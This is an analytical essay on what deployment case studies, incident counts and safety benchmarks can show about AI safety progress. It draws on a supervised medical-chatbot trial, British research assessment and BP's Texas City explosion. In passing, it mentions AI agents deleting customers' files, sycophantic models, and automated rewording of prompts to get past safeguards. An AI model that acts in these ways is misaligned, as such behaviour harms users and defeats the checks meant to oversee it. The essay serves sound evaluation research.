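# Deployment case studies and field-wide metrics as evidence of AI safety progress

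## What the two kinds of evidence are

Regulators, hospitals, insurers and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can use two kinds of evidence to judge whether AI is becoming safer. Deployment case studies are detailed accounts of one system in use in one place. Field-wide metrics are figures meant to cover all of AI, such as a yearly count of accidents. The two can seem to disagree about the same year, as they did in 2025.

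From April to November 2025, a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE, a chatbot that Google built on its Gemini language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text). Before their urgent care appointments, 100 patients typed their symptoms to AMIE and answered its questions while a doctor followed each chat on a shared screen. The doctor was to intervene if anyone seemed to be in immediate danger, if the chat was distressing the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that no doctor had to intervene.

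In the same year, the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents, up from 233 the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, shows that the number stayed under 100 until 2022 and climbed steeply after that.

Both records can be accurate because they measure different things. The Boston doctors watched every chat, so they knew how many took place and how many they had stopped. The database's editors work from reports that people send them, so they can count the reports but don't hear about the uses in which nothing went wrong. Reports could increase because the systems got worse, more people used them, or more journalists wrote about them.

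A *deployment case study* is a detailed account of one AI system in use at a named site over a stated period, with its outcomes and the conditions that produced them. A site can include several locations. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' work for errors in 15 Penda Health clinics across Nairobi. The clinics shared an electronic records system and a team that encouraged staff to use the tool. The account needs to include these conditions as well as the outcomes, because a clinic without them may get a different result.

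A *field-wide metric* is a number meant to describe many AI systems at once. Examples include the incident count and the average score of leading models on a *safety benchmark*. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models on some safety property. To combine many systems into one number, whoever compiles it has to leave out most of the local conditions.

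### Claims about a site, a system and the field

People use this evidence to support claims of very different scope. They may claim that a system was safe at one place during one period (a *site claim*), that it is safe across the settings where people use it or will use it (a *system claim*), or that AI in general is becoming safer (a *field claim*).

The Boston study supports a site claim fairly directly, because it took place at the site and with the patients the claim is about. A reader might still dispute the word "safe", because the supervising doctor spoke to the patient in three of the chats, once to correct AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for a future one.

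The system claim does not follow, because the study excluded pregnant patients, people who came about their mental health, people whose records did not list English as their main language, and anyone who had only a mobile phone to chat on. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. The researchers had decent reasons for these exclusions (the hospital's ethics board required the exclusion of pregnant patients, and nobody had yet validated AMIE on psychiatric complaints), but a hospital that opened AMIE to everyone would be using it with patients the study never covered. The hospital would probably also do without the doctor on the screen, who in Boston stayed on after each chat to correct any mistakes.

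It is also unclear which system the claim would be about. Halfway through the study, after 50 patients, the researchers replaced the Gemini model underneath AMIE with a faster one because the chats had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible. But a hospital that buys a medical chatbot a year later will almost certainly get a different model from either.

A trial of AMIE is even further from supporting a claim about the whole field. Such a claim covers other companies' systems, about which the trial provides no information, and it concerns change, so it needs data from at least two points in time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as informative about one specific configuration, not as evidence about the effects of AI in general.

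Likewise, a field-wide metric doesn't show whether a particular deployment is safe. If the number of incidents worldwide halved next year, the Boston practice would know no more than before about whether AMIE was safe for its own patients. The worldwide count could fall while AMIE got worse, or while AMIE stayed the same and the practice's patients became sicker.

### Three meanings of progress

"AI is becoming safer" can mean that AI does less harm in total, that each use of AI is less likely to do harm, or that systems are safer than earlier systems of the same ability. All three are reasonable goals, and one can improve while another gets worse.

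Keeping them apart requires a measure of how much people use AI. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea from epidemiology and defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The natural unit of exposure is the mile for a robotaxi, the patient for a medical tool, and the conversation for a chatbot. The choice of unit matters because a chatbot whose users have longer and longer conversations could have a steady rate of harm per message but a rising rate per conversation.

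The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. It follows that

total harm = exposure × harm rate.

In an invented example, people hold 10 million conversations with chatbots in one year, and 1,000 of them end in harm, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The next year, 2,500 out of 50 million conversations end in harm. The rate has halved to 1 in 20,000, but there are two and a half times as many harmful conversations. It is therefore true both that chatbots became safer per conversation and that they did more damage in total.

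The formula also implies that total harm falls only if the harm rate shrinks by a larger factor than exposure grows. With five times the conversations, the rate would have to drop below a fifth of its old value, which here means fewer than 1 in 50,000. Growth on that scale is plausible. Weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rose about sixfold in two years, from 140 million in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to figures gathered by Mengesha and colleagues. If a developer cut the rate of harm per user by three quarters over such a period, total harm would still rise.

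Safety at a given level of capability is harder to measure because it requires comparing systems of similar capability. Capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, while an agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as sending emails or making payments) can also empty an account. In the invented figures below, the number of uses stays the same and both kinds of system become twice as safe from one year to the next, but many people switch from chatbots to agents.

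| | Uses, year 1 | Harms per 10,000 uses, year 1 | Uses, year 2 | Harms per 10,000 uses, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 9 million | 1 | 5 million | 0.5 |
| Agents | 1 million | 10 | 5 million | 5 |
| Together | 10 million | 1.9 | 10 million | 2.75 |

The overall harm rate rises by almost half, and total harm rises from 1,900 events to 2,750. Yet an engineer who compared each sort of system with its predecessor would report a large improvement. The overall rate could also fall without any system having improved, if people took up AI mainly for harmless chores.

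None of this arithmetic accounts for how severe the harms are. A wrong date and a death each count as one event unless the person counting decides otherwise. If small harms become rarer while grave ones become more common, it is hard to call the field safer in any of these senses.

### Construct validity and external validity

To calculate harms per use, someone must be able to recognise a harm. Researchers describe this problem with a term from psychology, *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Psychologists needed the idea because they can't observe a trait such as personality directly. They can only give people a test and argue that the answers reflect the trait.

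*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In one mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of primary-school word problems, and a model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. People can dispute whether word problems are a fair sample of reasoning, but they roughly agree on what mathematical reasoning is. They often don't agree on how to define safety concepts, and the paper gives "harmlessness" as an example of a concept with a contested definition. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only dangerous answers, but it would be useless to a patient who needed to know whether to go to hospital.

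A measure can also capture part of its subject well and miss the rest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as a separate issue, content validity, which is whether a test covers every relevant side of what it is supposed to measure. For example, a safety benchmark made up of requests for bomb recipes would not test whether a chatbot encourages a user's despair.

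Case studies and incident counts raise the same difficulty. The Boston doctors stopped chats that alarmed them at the time, so the number of stopped chats would miss any bad advice they failed to catch. Korom and colleagues, reviewing safety reports from the Nairobi clinics, distinguished harm that the tool's advice had caused from harm that the tool had failed to prevent. A tool can do poorly at preventing harm even if it causes none, so a reader who sees only the words "no harm" cannot tell which kind the writer meant.

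*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers found it. The setting includes the people, the tasks and the organisation around them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for a connection between where a system is tested and where it is used, and describes how that connection can fail when the inputs change or when the same inputs become associated with different outcomes. The inputs would change, for example, if a hospital's patients were older than those in the test. This problem can arise even within one practice. More than half of the urgent care visits at the Boston practice were by people over 60, but the patients who agreed to chat with AMIE tended to be younger.

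Future harm is harder to predict from past records when the system is a chatbot. What a user types next depends on the chatbot's last reply, the design of the screen and what the user wants from the conversation, so old transcripts do not determine what future ones will look like. Anyone who quotes a probability of harm for the coming year is assuming that next year's conversations will resemble those in the sample, and needs to justify that assumption.

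This test applies to benchmarks as well as case studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the science (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), uses the phrase "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

### Who has to decide

A dispute in Utah involves several of the people who need such evidence. State and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements for a chatbot from Doctronic, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it would not step in. The chatbot renews prescriptions without a doctor, which no other state had allowed. The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription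 pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes how, by October, the experiment had grown to include pilots from three more companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined.

These parties do not all need the same claim. Officials who grant a statewide waiver need a system claim, or something close to it. A health system considering joining wants to know what will happen in its own clinics next year, but a site claim covers only a past period. An insurer that covers the clinics against lawsuits has to estimate the harm rate, multiply it by the expected exposure and allow for the size of the payouts. Even with a low harm rate, its losses could be large if use is about to grow tenfold.

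Developers decide whether to release a model and to how many people, and they are often the only ones who know how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. An outsider checking a company's claim that its product does less harm per conversation may therefore have to estimate the number of conversations.

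Lawmakers come closest to needing a field claim because they write rules for many systems at once, and they cannot wait indefinitely for a good one. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry and research, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe, and which matter in a particular workplace.

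## What evaluation research has found about cases and indicators

Governments have long judged schools, hospitals and universities by written accounts and by statistics. Evaluation researchers call the statistics *indicators*, meaning numbers that stand in for something harder to measure. A field-wide metric is an indicator with a very wide scope. British universities offer an unusually good comparison of the two kinds of evidence, because their funding bodies have relied on expert judgement since the 1980s and have repeatedly asked whether numbers could replace it.

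### Research assessment in Britain

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise in which expert panels grade the research of British universities. About £1.6 billion of public money a year depended on the grades in 2015, according to Wired-Gov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF* (2015). In the 2014 round, published work made up 65 per cent of the assessment, the research environment 15 per cent, and impact, meaning the effect of research on the economy and society, 20 per cent (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, *The Metric Tide*, 2015). The panels judged impact mainly from narrative case studies.

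Universities submitted 6,975 case studies, each describing how a piece of research had led to a benefit outside academia. The panels, which included people who use research in their own work, graded them for reach and significance. Preparing this part of the exercise cost the universities an estimated £55 million, and some of them hoped that metrics would cost less. The universities minister, David Willetts, had ordered the review that became *The Metric Tide* to examine what role metrics could play.

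The statistical evidence is in a supplementary volume, *The Metric Tide* (2015), from the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE). HEFCE's analysts had the panels' grades for individual papers, which no earlier researchers had. They matched 149,670 pieces of work, 78 per cent of everything submitted, with 15 metrics that ranged from citation counts to tweets. Then they calculated how closely each metric's ranking of the work matched the panels' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best metric, a score for the journal's standing, reached 0.34. Citation counts reached 0.25 and tweets 0.09.

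These averages hide large differences between years and fields. The figure for citation counts was 0.38 for papers published in 2008, which had had more time to collect citations, and 0.15 for papers from 2013. In clinical medicine, it was 0.68 for the 2008 papers. In classics, the analysts could link only 17 per cent of the submitted work to the metrics, partly because classicists publish few journal articles.

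HEFCE also calculated what would have happened if a funder had replaced the panels with a rule giving the top grade to every 2008 paper with at least 41 citations. The rule would have picked 4,930 papers, of which the panels had given the top grade to 2,495, or about half. It would have missed another 2,545 papers that the panels put in that grade. Picking papers at random would have been right about a quarter of the time, so citations were informative, but not enough to decide a paper's grade.

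Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, argue that this was the wrong test, because the REF exists to grade institutions, and errors about single papers can cancel out when a university submits many of them. For each institution, they compared the share of papers in the most cited tenth of their field with the share that the panels had given the top grade. In five fields (economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health) the correlation was above 0.8. In physics, switching from panels to citations would typically have changed an institution's share of top-graded work by about 3 percentage points. They estimate that switching to a second physics panel would have changed it by only slightly less. That estimate depends on an assumption about how much reviewers differ, since nobody had measured it in the REF.

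Wilsdon and colleagues called the analysis of single papers superior to the analysis of whole departments. That is true for deciding whether to trust a metric about one paper, but a metric too unreliable for one paper may be good enough for a physics department. Similarly, a count that is uninformative about one hospital may still be useful for a country.

Traag and Waltman found that totals can correlate much more strongly than shares. In mathematics, the number of an institution's highly cited papers correlated at 0.96 with the number of its top-graded papers, but the correlation between the shares was 0.39. Big departments have more of everything, so almost any two totals will rise together. Two counts of AI incidents could likewise agree from year to year because both follow the growth in use.

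None of these statistics concern impact, for which Wilsdon and colleagues relied on consultation, earlier research and experience abroad. They mainly argue that each available indicator fits one type of impact. Patents, for example, may be evidence that research was used commercially, but not that it changed government policy. Australia counted patents, plant breeders' rights, registered designs and commercial income, and the reviewers heard concerns that this implied a narrow idea of what research is for. If funding depended on such a list, universities would favour research that scored well on it. This prediction is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on papers. The reviewers concluded that indicators could not replace the case studies, although they wanted more numbers inside them.

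The case studies may also make little difference to the results. According to *Assessing Research Excellence evaluating the Research Excellence Framework*, the scores for published work, environment and impact correlate so strongly that dropping any one of them would shift funding and rankings only a little. Perhaps good universities are good at all three, or perhaps the panels were partly grading reputation each time. Either way, a funder that only wanted a ranking could save money by dropping the case studies, but a funder would still need them to learn what the research had done for anybody.

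The funding bodies later commissioned another review, *Harnessing the Metric Tide* (Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon, 2022), which again advised against an all-metric REF. It concluded that the available indicators of impact "cannot approximate the richness of the current case study format", as Times Higher Education reported. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Wilsdon had chaired the 2015 review and Curry had been a member of it. Wilsdon rejected the suggestion that the outcome was decided in advance, according to Times Higher Education's *Metric Tide II ‘no foregone conclusion’, says REF review lead*. The funders' guidance for the next round, REF 2029 (2025), keeps the case studies, and engagement and impact will have a weight of 25 per cent, according to a briefing from Ulster University.

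### Who chooses and writes the case studies

Universities choose which case studies to submit, write them, and receive money if the panels rate them highly. In 2014 the panels gave one of the top two grades to 84 per cent of the impact they assessed. This figure does not measure how much British research has an impact, because universities had a strong incentive to leave out research that had none. Wilsdon and colleagues themselves describe the impacts as "self-selected".

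In *What makes a good REF impact case study?*, Brown calls a good case study "above all an exercise in storytelling". She also thinks "grimpact", research that harms society, deserves more attention. A university gains nothing by submitting a case study of such harm. Panel members told the 2015 reviewers that they had trouble checking the evidence for impact, especially when it was not numerical. In the section on research environment, they found it hard to tell a good environment from good writing about one.

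A company that publishes an account of its own AI product is in a similar position, but usually has no panel to satisfy. The account may be accurate in every detail and still be a poor guide to the company's other deployments. Readers seldom know how many other deployments there were or what happened in them, so they usually can't judge how representative the account is.

### General conclusions from a single case

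Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that whether researchers can generalise from a single case depends on the case and how they chose it. Many social scientists hold that nobody can generalise from one case, an objection that would apply even to a case that nobody had selected for its good news. But a physicist testing whether heavy and light objects fall at the same speed does not need a random sample of objects. A piece of lead and a feather in a tube without air are enough, because if those two fall together, nearly everything else will.

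Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. He gives the example of an occupational medicine clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage. The clinic picked a single workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the workers there had brain damage, workers at more careless firms probably had it too.

There are two kinds of critical case. A *most-likely case* is one in which a claim should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there counts against the claim in general. In the 1960s, sociologists tested the idea that well-paid workers were losing their working-class identity by studying Luton, a prosperous industrial town where this should have been happening if it was happening at all. They found a separate working-class culture there. A *least-likely case* is one in which a claim has the least chance of holding, so a success there supports the claim elsewhere. Robert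 Michels, who believed that a small elite ends up running every organisation, studied a grassroots organisation with strong democratic ideals. If even that organisation had a ruling elite, others probably did too.

The Boston trial of the medical chatbot AMIE was close to a most-likely case for the claim that such a chatbot is safe with patients, because doctors supervised it and the trial had exclusions. A series of dangerous chats under those conditions would have been a strong argument against using AMIE anywhere. The trial produced no such series, but this is weaker evidence in AMIE's favour because the conditions made success so likely.

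For a self-driving car, a least-likely case might be a crowded city centre on winter nights. If the car crashed no more often per mile there than human drivers do, we would expect it to manage in a dry suburb. But that inference depends on knowing which conditions are difficult for the car, and they may not be the ones people find difficult. A car that handles crowds well could still fail to recognise floodwater on an empty road.

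Flyvbjerg made this kind of mistake himself. He chose to study the city of Aalborg because he thought rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If powerful interests could override the planners in Aalborg, they could presumably do so all over the country. Halfway through the study, he discovered that Aalborg's chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than those in other cities, so the city was not the test he had intended. He had missed this because researchers had studied local planning far more than local power. People who pick a "hard" test for an AI system will often know even less about what makes it hard.

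A single case is most useful as evidence against a claim that something never happens. Flyvbjerg uses Karl Popper's example of one black swan refuting the claim that all swans are white. One confirmed case of an AI agent deleting a customer's files would likewise refute a vendor's promise that the agent cannot do so. But most safety claims are about rates. If the vendor had promised fewer than one such deletion in a million tasks, a single deletion would do little to show whether the promise was false.

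Quantitative social scientists have a more serious objection, to choosing cases by their outcome. The political scientist Barbara Geddes set it out in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan had repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes added developing countries that had grown slowly, many of which had also repressed their unions, the relationship largely disappeared. Similarly, someone who studied only successful hospital deployments of AI could find an enthusiastic senior doctor at every one, without learning that the failed deployments had enthusiastic doctors too.

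Flyvbjerg answers the related charge that case studies are biased toward verification, meaning that researchers find in them what they already believed. He replies that every method has this problem. Someone who designs a questionnaire also makes subjective choices about categories and variables, and is too far from the people in the study for them to correct a bad choice. He writes that researchers who do intensive case studies typically report that the material forced them to abandon their initial ideas. He also borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's argument that an explanation of one feature of a place implies dozens of other things about that place, and that a conscientious researcher will drop the explanation unless most of them turn out to be true.

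This is a decent defence of an honest researcher who spends years in one city. But the evidence comes mainly from case researchers describing their own work, and they may remember changing their minds more readily than they remember being stubborn. It also does not address Geddes's objection, because even an open-minded researcher cannot learn from one case what happened in the cases nobody wrote up. A better protection is to choose the site and say what would count as failure before anyone knows the outcome, as the researchers in Boston did. A critical case has to work this way, because it is informative only when difficulty was expected in advance.

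### What rewards do to an indicator

In 1966 Campbell and a co-author dismissed studies of a single group as having "almost no scientific value", but by 1975, as Flyvbjerg recounts, he was defending them. He became best known for what people now call *Campbell's law*, which he proposed in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials base decisions on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a crackdown on crime in Washington, D.C. Thefts of goods worth $50 or more counted as serious crimes, and police under pressure to bring the figures down recorded more stolen goods as worth slightly less.

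Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's by predicting damage to the activity as well as to the number.

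An invented example shows how the decay happens. Two clinics use the same AI tool, and each year the tool makes 40 errors at each of them. Nobody can observe errors directly, so managers count the reports that staff file:

reports = errors × share of errors reported.

Staff at both clinics report three-quarters of the errors, so each clinic files 30 reports. The managers then offer a bonus to any clinic with fewer than 20 reports. The first clinic retrains its staff and adjusts the tool, which cuts its errors to 24 and its reports to 18. The second tells its staff to report only errors that reached a patient. It still has 40 errors but files 12 reports.

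Both clinics collect the bonus, and the one that did nothing about its errors looks safer. The managers also can no longer tell what a fall in reports means. Before the bonus, it would probably have meant fewer errors, because nobody had a reason to change the share reported. Now it could mean either that there are fewer errors or that staff are reporting a smaller share of them. Staff at the second clinic also cannot learn from near misses they no longer report, which is a harm Campbell's law predicts.

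Universities have found comparable shortcuts. Respondents to Wilsdon and colleagues worried about "citation clubs", in which researchers cite one another to raise their counts, and about the neglect of whole disciplines that score badly. A university cannot easily abandon citation counts on its own. Gadd, Wilsdon and Curry report that university leaders asked how they could stop judging people by citations when universities are themselves ranked globally by citations. An AI developer that distrusts a popular benchmark may face the same difficulty if its customers still consult the benchmark's rankings.

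Neither law implies that every indicator becomes worthless. How quickly an indicator loses its value depends on how easily people can change the number without changing what it measures, how much they gain by doing so, and whether someone independent does the counting. For example, near misses on the road are much easier to leave unreported than traffic deaths. Campbell wrote about quantitative indicators, but narratives can be distorted too. When universities spend £55 million preparing their impact submissions, some of that money presumably goes into making the stories more persuasive.

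### The Texas City explosion

An indicator can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into a drum and shot out of its open stack. The resulting vapour cloud ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

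BP's managers watched the refinery's injury rate more closely than any other measure. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2007 that the rate in 2004 was the lowest in the site's history and far below the average for American refineries, even though three workers died there that year. The board concluded that relying on this rate had given a false picture of the danger of a major accident.

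A panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries and reached the same conclusion in January 2007. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety and improved it. But according to the panel, the company mistakenly treated its falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

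Minor injuries and explosions have different causes. Handrails and protective gloves reduce the number of injuries but do not repair a level gauge. Minor injuries are also so much more common than explosions that they dominate any combined rate. The combined rate therefore had good construct validity as a measure of everyday injuries and almost none as a measure of explosion risk. Similarly, a yearly fall in offensive answers from a company's chatbot does not show that its AI agents are less likely to delete a customer's records.

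Other evidence at the site did indicate the danger. The Chemical Safety Board found that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high liquid levels, and that the drum had been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Managers had not treated these as a warning about the unit. Two months before the explosion, consultants hired by the refinery's management reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the workers, based on interviews and a survey. Anyone who compared that report with the injury rate would have seen that they conflicted and had reason to ask what the rate didn't measure.

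### What indicators and cases do well

Indicators are good for comparing places and following change over time, even when they are inaccurate, as long as the inaccuracy stays about the same from place to place and from year to year. When the two clinics in the invented example each reported three-quarters of their errors, their totals were too low, but a comparison between them was fair. A comparison also needs a suitable denominator, as the mathematics departments showed, and a definition that does not change. Under these conditions, an indicator can reveal a pattern that no single site could notice, such as a small rise in harm spread over a thousand hospitals.

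Case studies are good for finding out how something happened and what it depended on. Investigators could not have learned from the injury rate that a gauge was faulty or that people were working in trailers next to a dangerous unit. They had to reconstruct the day and then the years before it. A successful deployment needs the same treatment, because its result may have depended on local conditions that another site lacks. Philosophers of science call these conditions support factors. Case studies can also deal with outcomes that have no common unit. A REF panel can weigh a new drug against a change in the law, which it could not do by counting patents. The weakness of case studies, as Flyvbjerg acknowledges, is breadth, and a researcher needs a large sample to learn how common something is.

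Organisations often use one kind of evidence to improve the other. British research councils collect reports from the scientists they fund, and Wilsdon and colleagues describe how the councils use them to find promising case studies and to see each one in the context of total output. This partly remedies selective storytelling, since a reader can check how unusual the success was. RAND Europe's *Standardising quantitative indicators of impact within REF case studies* describes a project that the funding bodies commissioned for the 2021 REF, to identify the indicators universities had used in their 2014 case studies and develop guidance for presenting them in a standard way.

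At Texas City, the case study came before the indicators. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry and its main union develop a standard set of process safety indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. Refineries that follow it count leaks of dangerous material by severity, as well as lesser events in which nobody is hurt, such as equipment exceeding its safe operating limits.

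## Safety benchmarks as a measure of the whole field

AI developers routinely quote safety benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside auditors use them when they advise on deployment. Comparing models by these scores is fair only if the benchmark's errors are about the same for every model, and several recent studies have tested whether they are.

### From test items to one number

Developers of a safety benchmark usually start with categories of harm, such as fraud or malware, and write or collect prompts for each one. They send every prompt to the model they are testing and store its answers. Because there may be thousands of answers, they often use a second language model, called the judge, to grade them. The judge follows a written rubric, and a cut-off grade separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The score is the share of answers on one side of the cut-off.

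HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions, uses a judge to grade each answer from 1 to 5 by how far it complies with a request that breaks an AI company's usage policy. Suppose a model answers 300 such requests, and grades of 4 and 5 count as unsafe. If 45 answers get a 4 and 15 get a 5, the unsafe rate is 60 out of 300, or 20 per cent. If the next version of the model got a 5 on all 60, its answers would be more dangerous but its unsafe rate would still be 20 per cent.

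Safety benchmarks can be used to describe the whole field by averaging the scores of several leading models or by tracking the best score from year to year. The result depends on the choice of harms, prompts, judge, rubric, cut-off and models, and a reader cannot tell from the final number alone what those choices were.

### The case for a common test

Suppose two teams each say they have made the same chatbot safer. If each team tests its own version on its own prompts, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the versions or the prompts. On a shared benchmark of 2,000 prompts, the first version might give 100 unsafe answers and the second 70. Researchers comparing the answers prompt by prompt might find 40 prompts on which only the first version failed and 10 on which only the second did. If the versions were equally safe, a split that uneven would come up less than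 once in 10,000 comparisons.

A drop from 5 per cent unsafe answers to 3.5 per cent is a small gain. A hospital would need several thousand real patients, split into two groups, to detect it, and the Boston trial of the medical chatbot AMIE had 100. Small gains matter because developers make many of them and need to know which changes to keep.

A benchmark can also cover situations that are rare in a clinic or would be unethical to create there. The Boston researchers excluded people who came about their mental health, but anyone can send a chatbot a thousand invented messages from suicidal patients without putting a patient at risk. Outsiders can also run a public benchmark. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks, one of whom valued them as a way to hold developers accountable that is independent of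 the developers' own work.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score may rise only because models have become better at tests in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this was likely true of models at the time.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put all the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most between models. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so this sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and served as a general capability score. Llama-3 70B, one of the larger models, scored 4.58, and a Qwen model less than a hundredth of its size scored −7.56.

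Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how well this ranking correlated with the ranking by capability. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the reverse of the other. The researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, two capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

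| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
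| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that would help make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability and the computing power spent on training. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. One of their examples is a part of the bias test BBQ in which the text contains the answer to the question. BBQ includes this part as a contrast to the real test, in which the text leaves the answer open. Scores on this part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

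A safety benchmark can measure a real benefit even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If TruthfulQA captures what it is supposed to, more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, which leaves their users better off. But this improvement would probably have come anyway as models grew, so it is poor evidence that safety work succeeded. It also cannot show that systems are safer than earlier systems of the same ability, which is one of the three things people mean by progress.

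A low correlation with capability shows only that the benchmark measures something else. That could be safety, but random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A negative correlation means that more capable models score worse. This was a worrying discovery for sycophancy, but it follows from the design of WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safer.

The correlations don't show why capable models score well. Companies with the money to train large models may also spend more on making them safe. But Ren and colleagues also reported results for 27 base models, which had not yet had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70 among these models, so safety work at the chatbot stage cannot be the main reason.

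Even the choice of formula can determine what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same general-knowledge test. The Brier score, a common formula that also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a formula that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

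Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. Research has since turned to a different problem, which is that safety benchmarks often disagree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites work in which the same model refused between 13 and 58 per cent of requests, depending on the test of excessive refusal. It also cites a 2026 study by David Gringras that found almost no generalisation from one safety benchmark to another. If all safety benchmarks simply measured capability, they would agree much more. They probably disagree because many of them concern refusals, and resistance to jailbreaks was among the properties that did not rise with capability in 2024.

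### What a pass rate leaves out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the broadest survey of what these tests contain. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends, but the counts are lopsided enough that some errors would not change the overall pattern.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 per cent) test only for risks researchers have already documented, using prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of an expected risk, for example by automatically rewording prompts until one gets past the safeguards. Only two use methods that could reveal a harm nobody had foreseen, such as letting several AI agents interact and watching what they do. A field-wide average of these scores will therefore mostly measure how well developers have dealt with known risks. It could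 improve every year while a new kind of harm spread, much as BP's injury rate improved before the Texas City explosion.

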